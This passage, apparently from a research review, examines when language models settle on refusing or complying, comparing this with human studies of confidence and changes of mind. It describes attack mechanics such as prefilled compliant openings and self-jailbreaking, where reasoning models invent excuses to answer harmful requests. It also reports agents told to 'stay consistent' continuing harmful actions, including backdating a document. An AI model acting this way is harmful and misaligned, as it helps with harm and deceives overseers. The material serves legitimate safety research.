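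The researchers trained a probe to predict that outcome from the hidden state at the first token of thinking. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen request that the model later refused above a randomly chosen one that it answered. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Across the models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 when the researchers assessed harmful and harmless requests separately. When they converted the probe's scores into yes-or-no predictions, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) was 76% to 88%.

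The best score on the two sets of requests combined was 0.97, but this is weaker evidence of an early decision, because a probe can do well on a mixed set just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Within the harmful set, it has to predict which requests the model will refuse. A similar classifier that saw only the opening word did little or no better than chance.

The outcome was hard to read during most of the request and became much easier to read near the end, just before the model began writing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a medical model, using a method that puts the model's internal state into words. In 11 of 14 requests that the model refused, signs of concern about safety appeared while it was still processing the request. Refusal language appeared at that stage in only 5, but in all 14 once the answer had started. The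 sample is small, and in six other cases the same signs of concern appeared but the model complied.

### Whether the reasoning changes the outcome

A probe can detect a leaning that later reasoning overturns, so Ri and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning to see what the model would do. Kiani and colleagues similarly used short waits to find out what a monkey would have chosen partway through a trial.

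For each request, the researchers sampled eight stretches of reasoning and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut, they had the model write eight final answers. If *q* is the share of these answers that refused, then

$$\text{Continuation variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[4q(1-q)\big],$$

where the average is over the eight stretches of reasoning. The value is 0 if all the answers from a given cut agree and 1 if they split evenly. If each answer were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875, because eight flips often split unevenly by chance.

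At the 20% mark, average continuation variance was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further as the reasoning went on. If one answer out of eight differs from the rest, the variance is 0.44, so all eight answers must have agreed after more than half of the cuts. A sizeable minority of cuts could still have left the outcome undecided. If the outcome was a coin flip after a fifth of the cuts and completely settled after the rest, the average would be about 0.18.

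This test does not show whether a model decided before it began reasoning or during the first fifth of its reasoning. To find out, Ri and colleagues compared each model's answers with reasoning turned on and off, using 32 answers per request in each condition. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

No model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal when reasoning was turned on. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

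The reasoning often looks less settled than these results suggest, with sentences that lean one way and then the other. To test whether these reversals affect the final answer, the researchers had three leading commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. They found places where the stance changed sides, cut the reasoning just before and just after the change, and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. If the new stance influenced the answers, the refusal rate should have changed in the same direction.

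Between 15% and 34% of the stretches of reasoning contained such a reversal. Most reversals, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About 74% happened when at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the reversal were on the same side, either refusing or complying. In these cases the model appeared to weigh the request after the outcome was nearly settled.

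The labels are somewhat uncertain, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of sentences in a check. Only a minority of reversals had a significant effect, but between 87% and 98% of those moved the outcome in the direction the text implied. These models can therefore reconsider in their reasoning, although they seldom do.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in reasoning models, which rarely explored harmful lines of thought. When they did, their final answers tended to become more harmful too. The models seldom followed a dangerous idea far enough to understand it and then returned to a safe answer.

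### When an early decision is a good one

Ri and colleagues caution that an early decision is not a fault in itself. For some requests, the right answer is obvious at once, and a model would gain nothing by hesitating. They also cite research on ordinary reasoning questions, in which the answer was often readable from the first tokens when the question was easy and much less so when it was hard.

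That defence only partly holds here. The harmful requests came from datasets designed to disguise a request's purpose or get past safety training, and the models got many of them wrong. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B erred more often by refusing, complying with 26.5% of the harmful requests and refusing 44.9% of the harmless ones. On requests this difficult, a model that used its reasoning well should have corrected more of its early decisions.

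The researchers tried nine existing defences, and none reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal for any of the four models. One of them, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%.

The findings may not extend to the strongest models, which are much larger and mostly closed to this kind of inspection. In five additional open models, including one with 32 billion parameters, the researchers again found that the hidden states of responses that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance were far apart at the first token, closer together during the reasoning and far apart at the end. They did not repeat their main interruption tests on these models.

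### Models that reason their way out of a refusal

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe what looks like a change of mind. They gave 313 harmful requests to open models that had received extra training in mathematics, code or other reasoning. One model, when asked for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop, recognised that the request was a problem. It then supposed, though nothing in the request suggested it, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and it helped.

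Before the extra training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Afterwards they did so 60% to 95% of the time, and 20% to 60% of the harmful answers included reasoning of this sort. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly written that the request was harmful or illegal. The models could therefore still recognise harm, and when asked directly, they classified the requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy.

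To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach paused one model, s1.1-7B, whenever it wrote one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier text unchanged. They scored the model's hidden states along two directions, one associated with complying and one with perceiving harm. Over 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed neither score by more than 0.2.

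The rewriting test shows that the excuses affected the model internally. It doesn't show how many harmful answers they caused, because it measured hidden states rather than final answers. Another measurement in the same paper fits the idea of an early decision. At the last token of the request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards complying, whereas the model it was trained from leaned strongly towards refusing. So in at least some cases, the model may have changed its stated judgement of the request without ever having been on course to refuse.

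The outcome could still change, however. The more the researchers artificially increased the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse, the more often the model refused. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the original training also raised the refusal rate above 95%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still had such an excuse in their reasoning, so the model had mostly learned to refuse in spite of its excuses.

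A reversal can also come at the end of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in which poorly aligned reasoning models had a strong internal tendency to refuse through most of their thinking, but this tendency fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. That is hard to reconcile with an outcome settled in the first fifth. But the two studies used different models and measures, and a tendency that a probe can detect may not be the one that controls the answer.

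*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that most of the models studied refused on the basis of a narrow internal signal of harm and made little use of their broader moral knowledge. One model that deliberated before answering relied on a similar signal but appeared to be open to persuasion in both directions. An argument that excused a harmful request turned a near-certain refusal into compliance, and an argument that cast suspicion on a harmless request led the model to refuse. A change of mind requires this responsiveness to evidence, but a dishonest user can exploit it.

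### Answers that open with a refusal and then comply

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, on 300 harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For each request, they recorded the probability that the answer would open with a refusal, then checked what followed. When the model began to refuse, it usually did not finish refusing, so its first tokens did not settle the whole answer.

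| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Opened with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the code model was almost certain to refuse at the start, more than two thirds of its answers turned harmful. By contrast, the base models that Qi and colleagues tested nearly always completed a refusal once given its first few words. The difference is probably that the base models had learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, while the code model had since learned to produce harmful content. An opening constrains the rest of an answer only as far as the model's training makes that continuation likely.

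The result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had deliberately damaged, so it does not show how often ordinary models do this. It is still relevant to designing a defence. Tian and colleagues built one that preserves the original model's first-token probabilities and also trains the model on complete refusals. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 pairings of model and test that they tried.

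### Position or time

The models discussed so far write their answers in order, so it is unclear whether the first tokens matter because of their position in the answer or because they are fixed first. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two, because they can fill in an answer in any order. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, based on all the text fixed so far, including text that comes later in the answer than the blanks being filled.

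In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied the divergence measure from the 2024 study to two safety-trained versions of LLaDA, an open diffusion model. They filled in harmful answers in three different orders, which were left to right, by the model's confidence, and at random. In all three, the safety-trained models differed most from the base model in the earliest steps, and the difference faded quickly. With a random order, the earliest steps can fill in any part of the answer, so position alone cannot explain the result.

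Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, tested the effect on behaviour by fixing a short phrase at different places in a 128-token answer before the first step, then letting the model fill in the rest. The phrase was either a refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't help you.") or an agreement to help ("Sure, here are the following steps:"). They used two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

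| Model and phrase | No phrase | At 1% of the answer | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA safety-trained, "Sure" | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream safety-trained, "Sure" | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

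Fixing a phrase at the start of generation changed the results wherever the phrase appeared in the answer. Even three quarters of the way through LLaDA's answer, the compliant phrase raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 29.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps matter regardless of position, but have a greater effect when the phrase comes first in the answer. The table supports this well for LLaDA, but a phrase in the second half of Dream's answer had only a small effect, so position seems to matter more for that model.

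In one example, the safety-trained model filled in a refusal before the compliant phrase and harmful instructions after it. Neighbouring text evidently still has a strong influence, even when the model has access to the whole answer.

The researchers then varied when they intervened. At a chosen step, they checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the model's top prediction for any blank and, if so, fixed that word in place. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but after about the eighth step it made little difference. That may be partly because they had fewer chances to intervene later, since they left the answer unchanged when neither word was a top prediction.

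A simpler explanation, which might cover both left-to-right and diffusion models, is that each new token has to fit the text already fixed, and the more fixed text there is, the less any one token can change. In a left-to-right model, position, time and the amount of fixed text increase together, but in a diffusion model position can vary independently of the other two, and the experiments suggest that it then matters less. None of the experiments varied the amount of fixed text while holding the step constant, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

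### Keeping a refusal signal before it fades

Diffusion models often predict refusal words while generating answers that turn out to be unsafe. Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 positions of each answer and recorded whether a refusal word was ever the model's top prediction for any of them. In LLaDA, this happened in 98% of unsafe answers and 100% of safe ones, but the model fixed a refusal word in place in only 4.1% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. Refusal words also remained top predictions for fewer consecutive steps in unsafe answers, an average of 7.4 compared with 21.3 in safe ones. Dream showed the same pattern.

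The researchers turned this into a rule for keeping a refusal signal if it is early, persistent and stronger than the signal to comply. At step *t* and position *i*, let *m*<sub>ref</sub> be the total probability of a set of refusal words and *m*<sub>cmp</sub> the total probability of words such as "sure" and "step". The rule requires

$$m_{\text{ref}}^{i}(t) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{ref}}^{i}(t) \ge m_{\text{cmp}}^{i}(t) + \delta,$$

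and at least one refusal word must be among the model's most likely candidates. If all of this holds for three consecutive steps near the start of the process, at a position near the start of the answer, the software fixes the most likely refusal word there.

The rule compares two competing signals, much like the decision variable in the moving-dots experiment, but it does not add up evidence over time. It triggers a refusal if a signal barely meets the conditions for three steps, but not if a strong signal lasts only two. The threshold *τ* is also very low, at a probability of about 0.006 for LLaDA and 0.002 for Dream, so most of the selectivity has to come from the other conditions.

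The rule needs no training, but its benefits were uneven. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which both models did relatively badly, the rule reduced unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Under an attack designed for diffusion models, the rates on the same requests fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. On another set, LLaDA did slightly worse with the rule, with 1.6% unsafe answers instead of 1.3%.

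Accuracy on mathematics problems and news classification hardly changed. But those tasks rarely give a model reason to refuse, so they are a poor test of whether the rule would make it refuse harmless requests because of a passing doubt.

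## Confidence as the signal to reconsider

The rule for diffusion models keeps a refusal signal that has lasted three steps. A decision-maker could instead keep estimating how likely its current choice is to be right, which psychologists call confidence, and reconsider when the estimate drops too low. This works only if confidence keeps responding to evidence after the choice, and if choosing does not itself raise it.

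### Reporting a choice and its confidence in one movement

Most experiments ask people how confident they are after they have chosen, by which time they may have processed more evidence. To remove that delay, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, had people report their choice and their confidence at the same time. Participants watched moving dots and then pushed a handle from the centre of a square to one of its four corners, choosing a left corner for leftward motion or a right corner for rightward motion. On each side, one corner was a cautious bet that won or lost 1 point, and the other was a bold bet that won 2 points or lost 3.

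The payoffs determine when the bold bet is worth taking. If *p* is the probability of being right, the bold bet earns more on average when

$$2p - 3(1-p) > p - (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The researchers analysed about 9,000 trials from each of three participants and 5,000 from a fourth. The participants' fitted thresholds were 0.71, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.75, so all four were slightly more cautious than the payoffs justified.

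### Why a slow choice deserves less confidence

The model behind these fits keeps two running totals. One adds up evidence for right and against left, the other does the reverse, and the first to reach the bound determines the choice. The totals tend to move in opposite directions because they draw on the same dots, but each also has its own noise, so the gap between them can vary when one reaches the bound. The larger the gap, the more likely the choice is to be correct.

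Time carries information too. Confidence in the model is the log-odds of being right,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{both totals, time taken})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{both totals, time taken})},$$

which is 0 for an even chance and 0.69 for a probability of two thirds. The strength of the motion varied from trial to trial, and a decision that takes a long time probably came from weak motion, where errors are common.

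A simplified version with one total shows the size of this effect. If left and right are equally likely, and so are several possible drift rates *μᵢ*, a total of *x* after *t* seconds gives

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{\sum_i e^{\mu_i x - \mu_i^2 t/2}}{\sum_i e^{-\mu_i x - \mu_i^2 t/2}}.$$

With a bound of 0.7 and drift rates of 0.5 and 2, a choice made after 0.2 seconds of evidence has an 83% chance of being right. After 1.5 seconds the chance is only 70%, although the total evidence is the same. All four participants would have taken the bold bet in the first case and the cautious one in the second.

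This explains the odd finding that three of the four participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was strong. Strong motion presumably speeds up wrong decisions as well as right ones. The model fitted every participant's data worse when it based confidence on evidence alone or time alone, and the time-only version fitted much worse than the evidence-only version.

### Confidence that moves after the hand does

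As in the 2009 experiment, the dots vanished when people began to move their hand, before they had processed all the evidence. Model fits suggest that they used another 0.24 to 0.40 seconds of it after that. People changed their choice of direction, their confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and each change earned them 0.7 to 1.1 points on average.

Every participant revised their confidence more often than their choice of direction. The person who changed most often revised only the confidence level on 4.97% of trials, only the direction on 2.57% and both on 1.30%. A little late evidence can move someone between a bold and a cautious bet without changing which direction seems more likely.

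The dots support this explanation. The late random fluctuations had tended to favour people's first choice when they moved from the cautious to the bold corner, and the other side when they moved from bold to cautious. They had favoured the other side more strongly when people reversed direction.

However, people did not simply follow the updated odds. Van den Berg and colleagues fitted a model in which the thresholds could shift once the hand was moving, and the shifts mostly made change harder. The table converts the fitted values to probabilities.

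| Change | Probability at which it would happen with no shift | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious to bold, same direction | Above 71% to 78% | Above 84% to 93% |
| Bold to cautious, same direction | Below 71% to 78% | Below 43% to 58% |
| Reversing direction | Below 50% | Below 39% to 48.5% |

Each probability is the chance that the first choice was right. In the last row, people stayed with a direction even though they should by then have thought it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

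Effort probably explains part of this resistance. Someone heading for a bold corner could reach the other bold corner by moving across, but had to move diagonally backward to reach the opposite cautious corner. Accordingly, people who reversed needed a probability of only 61% to 67% to take the bold bet on the new side.

In this model, commitment raises the level of doubt a person needs before reversing but doesn't change their estimate of being right. That is a reasonable policy when reversing has drawbacks. If choosing inflated the estimate, the fault would be more serious, because the person would also misjudge the risk. A uniform increase in confidence doesn't fit these results, because it would have made changing from cautious to bold easier, and people found it harder.

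### Whether confidence is a separate judgement

Some psychologists hold that confidence is a second-order judgement, meaning that people form it by assessing their own decision. In one version of this view, people who find they have chosen "left" infer that they must have had some evidence for it, and they may also consider how easy the choice felt. Supporters point out that people can do better than chance while reporting that they are guessing, and can be overconfident when the evidence is ambiguous.

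They also point to experiments in which confidence distinguishes right choices from wrong ones better or worse than the evidence behind the choice should allow. Van den Berg and colleagues showed that such a mismatch can arise without a separate judgement. For each person and motion strength, they calculated how much more likely a bold bet was after a correct first choice than after an error, using the odds ratio

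$$\frac{P(\text{bold}\mid\text{correct})\,/\,P(\text{cautious}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{bold}\mid\text{error})\,/\,P(\text{cautious}\mid\text{error})}.$$

They calculated the measure twice, first from the corner the hand initially headed for and then from the confidence level it finally reached. The second value was higher in 18 of 19 comparisons, and reliably higher in 13. An experimenter who saw only the first choice and the final confidence might have concluded that they came from different processes, when the confidence report was just based on a fraction of a second more evidence.

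This undermines one common argument for second-order confidence without ruling it out. The experiment involved only four highly practised people and a simple task, and reporting choice and confidence in one movement may have encouraged them to base both on the same evidence. The study's model also predicted too much confidence at the weakest motion strength. A more direct test would measure confidence, erase the memory of the choice, and measure confidence again, which is impossible with people but easy with a language model.

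### Hiding a model's own answer from it

In some conditions of their study of city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx" before asking again. They measured confidence from the model's probabilities for the tokens "a" and "b", rescaled so that answers given 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The conditions varied whether the first answer was hidden or shown, whether the advice agreed, disagreed or was blank, and the adviser's stated accuracy, which had six levels from 50% to 100%.

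Gemma's average confidence in its original choice was almost exactly right when that answer was hidden and the advice was blank, but 0.21 too high when the answer was visible. The question was the same and Gemma had no new information about the city, so seeing the answer must have caused the increase. The other models showed the same bias to different degrees.

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the first answer was visible | Rise in confidence | Changes after contrary advice, answer hidden | Changes after contrary advice, answer visible |
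|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 points | 0.21 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 points | 0.20 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15 points | 0.14 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 25 points | Not measured | 81.8% | 36.2% |

OpenAI did not give access to token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so there is no confidence figure for it. It is also a less clear case of bias, because its first answer may summarise reasoning that it can no longer consult, and giving weight to such an answer would be sensible. The Gemma models answered in a single letter, with no earlier working to summarise.

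One possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the conversation than to what they learned in training. The researchers tested this by inventing cities and listing all their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything relevant was in the conversation. Gemma 3 12B still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was not (33.2%).

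The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that Gemma favours an answer because it gave that answer itself. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made Gemma more likely to discount the answer.

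These results resemble the second-order account of confidence more than the one in the moving-dots model, because the language model treats its choice as further evidence that the choice was right.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same models gave way too easily when someone disagreed with them. To define "too easily", Kumaran and colleagues compared them with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, its confidence should become

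$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}.$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, this would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. The ratio was 3.40 for the larger Gemma model and 2.44 for GPT-4o. Advice that agreed with the models had close to the ideal effect, with ratios between 1.08 and 1.26.

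Gemma 3 12B switched answers too readily. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so the model should ideally have switched only when its initial confidence was below 50%. Its actual cut-off, the confidence at which it was equally likely to switch or stay, was 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the cut-offs were 92% and 96%.

Models therefore have two opposing biases, which nearly cancelled out in the Gemma models. When the models could see their first answer and were given contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B's average final confidence was only 0.09 too high, and the larger version's was almost exactly right. GPT-4o's was 0.25 too low, because contrary advice affected it much more than its bias toward its first answer did. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential.

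If this pattern carries over to harmful answers, an outside objection could stop a model that would not have stopped on its own. A user's objection could be just as effective at getting a model to abandon a refusal, since the advice experiments give no reason to expect models to be swayed only in the safe direction.

### The same bias in newer models

The models in that study are old by current standards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested a related effect in six open models and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2. They placed a possible answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

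Confidence was measured in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true", a percentage it stated, and a phrase it chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high". When the answer was in the model's turn, confidence was higher by an average of 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively across the open models, and by 8, 11 and 22 points for GPT-5.2.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all four options for each question, so the answer presented as the model's own was often not one it would have given. The model's confidence rose anyway. This is relevant to the openings that safety researchers supply, because it suggests that a model can be somewhat more confident in words that appear in its own turn, even if somebody else wrote them.

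This experiment only partly repeated the hidden-answer experiment, because the answer was always visible and the models could not change it. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Still, the effect appeared in all the models tested, and also on mathematics problems and questions without listed options. An easy remedy may be to ask a model to assess its answer as if the user had written it, which made its confidence more accurate.

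Even a random choice can affect a model's later preferences. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers used random sampling to choose one of several options for a model and put that choice in the conversation history. The model's later preference matched the choice about 99% of the time. When asked to explain the choice, the model gave reasons that fitted it, although the choice had been random.

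### Confident people and contrary evidence

People also become less open to correction after a confident choice, though through a different mechanism. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed participants a set of moving dots, asked them to judge the direction of motion and rate their confidence, and then showed them more dots before a final choice. The second set always moved in the same direction as the first, so it could help participants correct their errors.

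Confidence and accuracy usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. To separate them, the researchers had some dots move in the wrong direction. In one condition, they increased the share of dots moving each way while keeping the task equally difficult. People became slightly more confident, by 0.024 on a scale that ends at 1, but no more accurate. The more a person's confidence rose, the more their changes of mind tended to decrease, with a correlation of −0.69 across 28 people.

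High confidence could reduce changes of mind in two ways. A confident person may start the second decision closer to the original choice, which is reasonable if they had strong evidence for it. They may also process the new evidence unequally, which is a bias. Rollwage and colleagues found both effects when they fitted a decision model to data from a second group of 23 people, and the effect of unequal processing was larger.

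The researchers then recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 25 more people. They trained a classifier on recordings from the first set of dots to track, moment by moment, whether brain activity favoured left or right, and measured how quickly its output changed during the second set. After a confident choice, the output changed faster when the new dots supported the choice and hardly changed when they contradicted it.

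The design makes this result less certain than it looks. Because both sets of dots moved the same way, the second set always supported correct choices and contradicted errors. A lapse of attention that caused a confident error might also have weakened the response to the second set. The brain recordings relied on people's own confidence ratings, so they are less direct evidence that confidence was the cause.

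Other research suggests that people can give contrary evidence too much weight when judging what they have already seen. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people judged the average colour of eight shapes. Their confidence depended too heavily on the shapes that conflicted with their choice. Earlier studies found the opposite. According to *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments*, someone who decides that dots are moving up seems to base their confidence on the upward motion and discount the downward motion.

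The two main findings can both be right, because Boldt and colleagues studied how people rate a choice from evidence they already have, while the brain recordings concern evidence that arrives later. The later evidence matters more for changing course. Confident people seem to take in too little of it, while the language models in the advice experiments reacted to it too strongly.

### Agents told to stay consistent

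Models increasingly work as agents, which choose each action after reading a log of earlier ones. A harmful step in the log resembles a harmful opening in an answer. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested whether models continue to act harmfully after such steps. Each of 100 scenarios describes three harmful actions already taken and offers four next actions, two safe and two unsafe. In one, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and used it to plan their revision, and the options range from telling the instructor to sharing the answers with friends.

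When given a neutral instruction to pick an action, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe one. Adding one sentence that told the model its behaviour must stay consistent with the strategy in the history almost completely reversed this result.

| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
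| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The sentence had little effect without the harmful history. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. When one of the three was harmful, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe action every time, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 44% of scenarios, and GPT-5.5 did so in at most 3%. With two harmful actions, the rates rose to 98% for Sonnet and 76% for GPT-5.5.

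Some models escalated the misconduct rather than just continuing it. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and their advisor asks for the raw data. Of the 13 models that chose unsafely when told to be consistent, nine picked the worst option, backdating a document so that the exclusions looked planned.

The results are weaker evidence of commitment than they appear. Those four models all scored zero in the neutral condition, so three harmful steps in the log were not enough to make them continue. They continued when given a direct order whose meaning depended on the log, so the experiment may mostly measure obedience to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model. Smaller models may have resisted because they were worse at working out what consistency required. The models also had not taken the earlier steps themselves, since Rodríguez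 Salgado wrote them, and they answered without reasoning first.

Gemini is the exception, because it mostly chose unsafe actions even without the order. The arrangement of the options explains part of this, since its rate of unsafe choices fell from 76% to 47% when the researcher rearranged them. The exact figures for other models are also uncertain. In a second run with three harmful steps, Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions about 70% of the time instead of 91%.

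The practical risk for developers is the same whichever explanation is right. An ordinary instruction to be consistent can lead an agent with a bad step in its log to take another bad step.

### Token probabilities, probe scores and stated confidence

A system that tells a model to reconsider when the model's confidence is low needs a way to measure that confidence. It can read the probability the model gave to its answer, train a probe on the model's hidden states, or ask the model how sure it is, but these methods may give different results.

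Kumaran (2026) compared all three in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose either to commit, by showing the answer to an imaginary user, or to reply "I don't know". The rating prompt did not mention this later choice. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning.

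The study scored each signal by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later commit than whether its answer was right. On a scale of verbal labels, its score was typically 0.13 higher for commitment than for correctness, while for token probabilities the difference was about 0.02.

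Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by the answer that is largely separate from the evidence for it. Stated confidence would predict commitment better than correctness even if a model simply reported its estimated chance of being right and committed whenever that estimate was high enough, because correctness also depends on things the model does not know. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, with a typical score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

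Probes of Gemma 4's hidden states showed a similar separation between the model's readiness to commit to an answer and whether that answer was right. Just after the model had answered, and before it saw the question about committing, one probe predicted its later decision with a score of 0.94. Another probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, scored only 0.66. The first probe had scored only 0.68 before the model answered, so most of the readiness to commit appeared once there was an answer. Shifting the hidden states along a direction linked to low stated confidence made the model reply "I don't know" more often, which suggests that this readiness affects behaviour.

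In four reasoning models, stated confidence also tracked commitment more closely than correctness. Their token probabilities predicted correctness worse than stated confidence did in four of the seven cases where both were available, probably because a reasoning model has largely resolved its uncertainty before it writes the final answer.

Combining these results with the experiments on ownership gives a partial answer to which signals a model's own commitment distorts.

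| Signal | Accuracy in separating right from wrong answers, without reasoning | Effect of the model's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | Confidence higher by 0.14 to 0.21 when the answer is visible |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.66 in Gemma 4 | Not tested |
| Stated confidence | 0.51 to 0.68 | Confidence higher by 18 to 27 points when the answer is in the model's turn |

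Token probabilities are therefore also subject to the bias towards a visible answer. They were the most accurate signal when the model first chose, but Kumaran and colleagues used them to measure this bias. The timing of the reading seems to matter as much as the type of signal. A probability read at the first choice reflects the evidence fairly well, while one read after the answer is in the conversation partly reflects the answer itself. The two effects in the last column come from different experiments, so their sizes do not show which signal is affected more.

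A probe's vulnerability depends on what it has learned to detect. A probe that detects readiness to commit would give high confidence exactly when a model is set to continue. For a harmful answer, the relevant probe would detect harmfulness instead, but earlier findings differ on whether that signal persists. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that the internal signal of harm did not weaken after a supplied opening, whereas Yong and Bach found that it weakened when a model invented excuses for a request. The difference may be that an opening such as "Sure, here is how" only starts to comply, while an excuse gives the model a reason to treat the request as harmless.

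## Models trained to take back what they have written

A model trained on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples can break off a harmful answer, but the opening it has written stays in the text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) let models discard such an opening by adding a reset token to the vocabulary, a symbol that only the model can write. When the token appears, the software returns only the text that follows it.

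The discarded opening stays in the model's context while it writes a second attempt, and can serve as a clue that something went wrong. The researchers assumed at most one reset per answer.

### How the training works

The training data pair each request *x* with a safe answer *y*⁺ and an unsafe answer *y*⁻. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, flagged the piece before the cut. If *h* is that piece and *R* is the reset token, fine-tuning minimises

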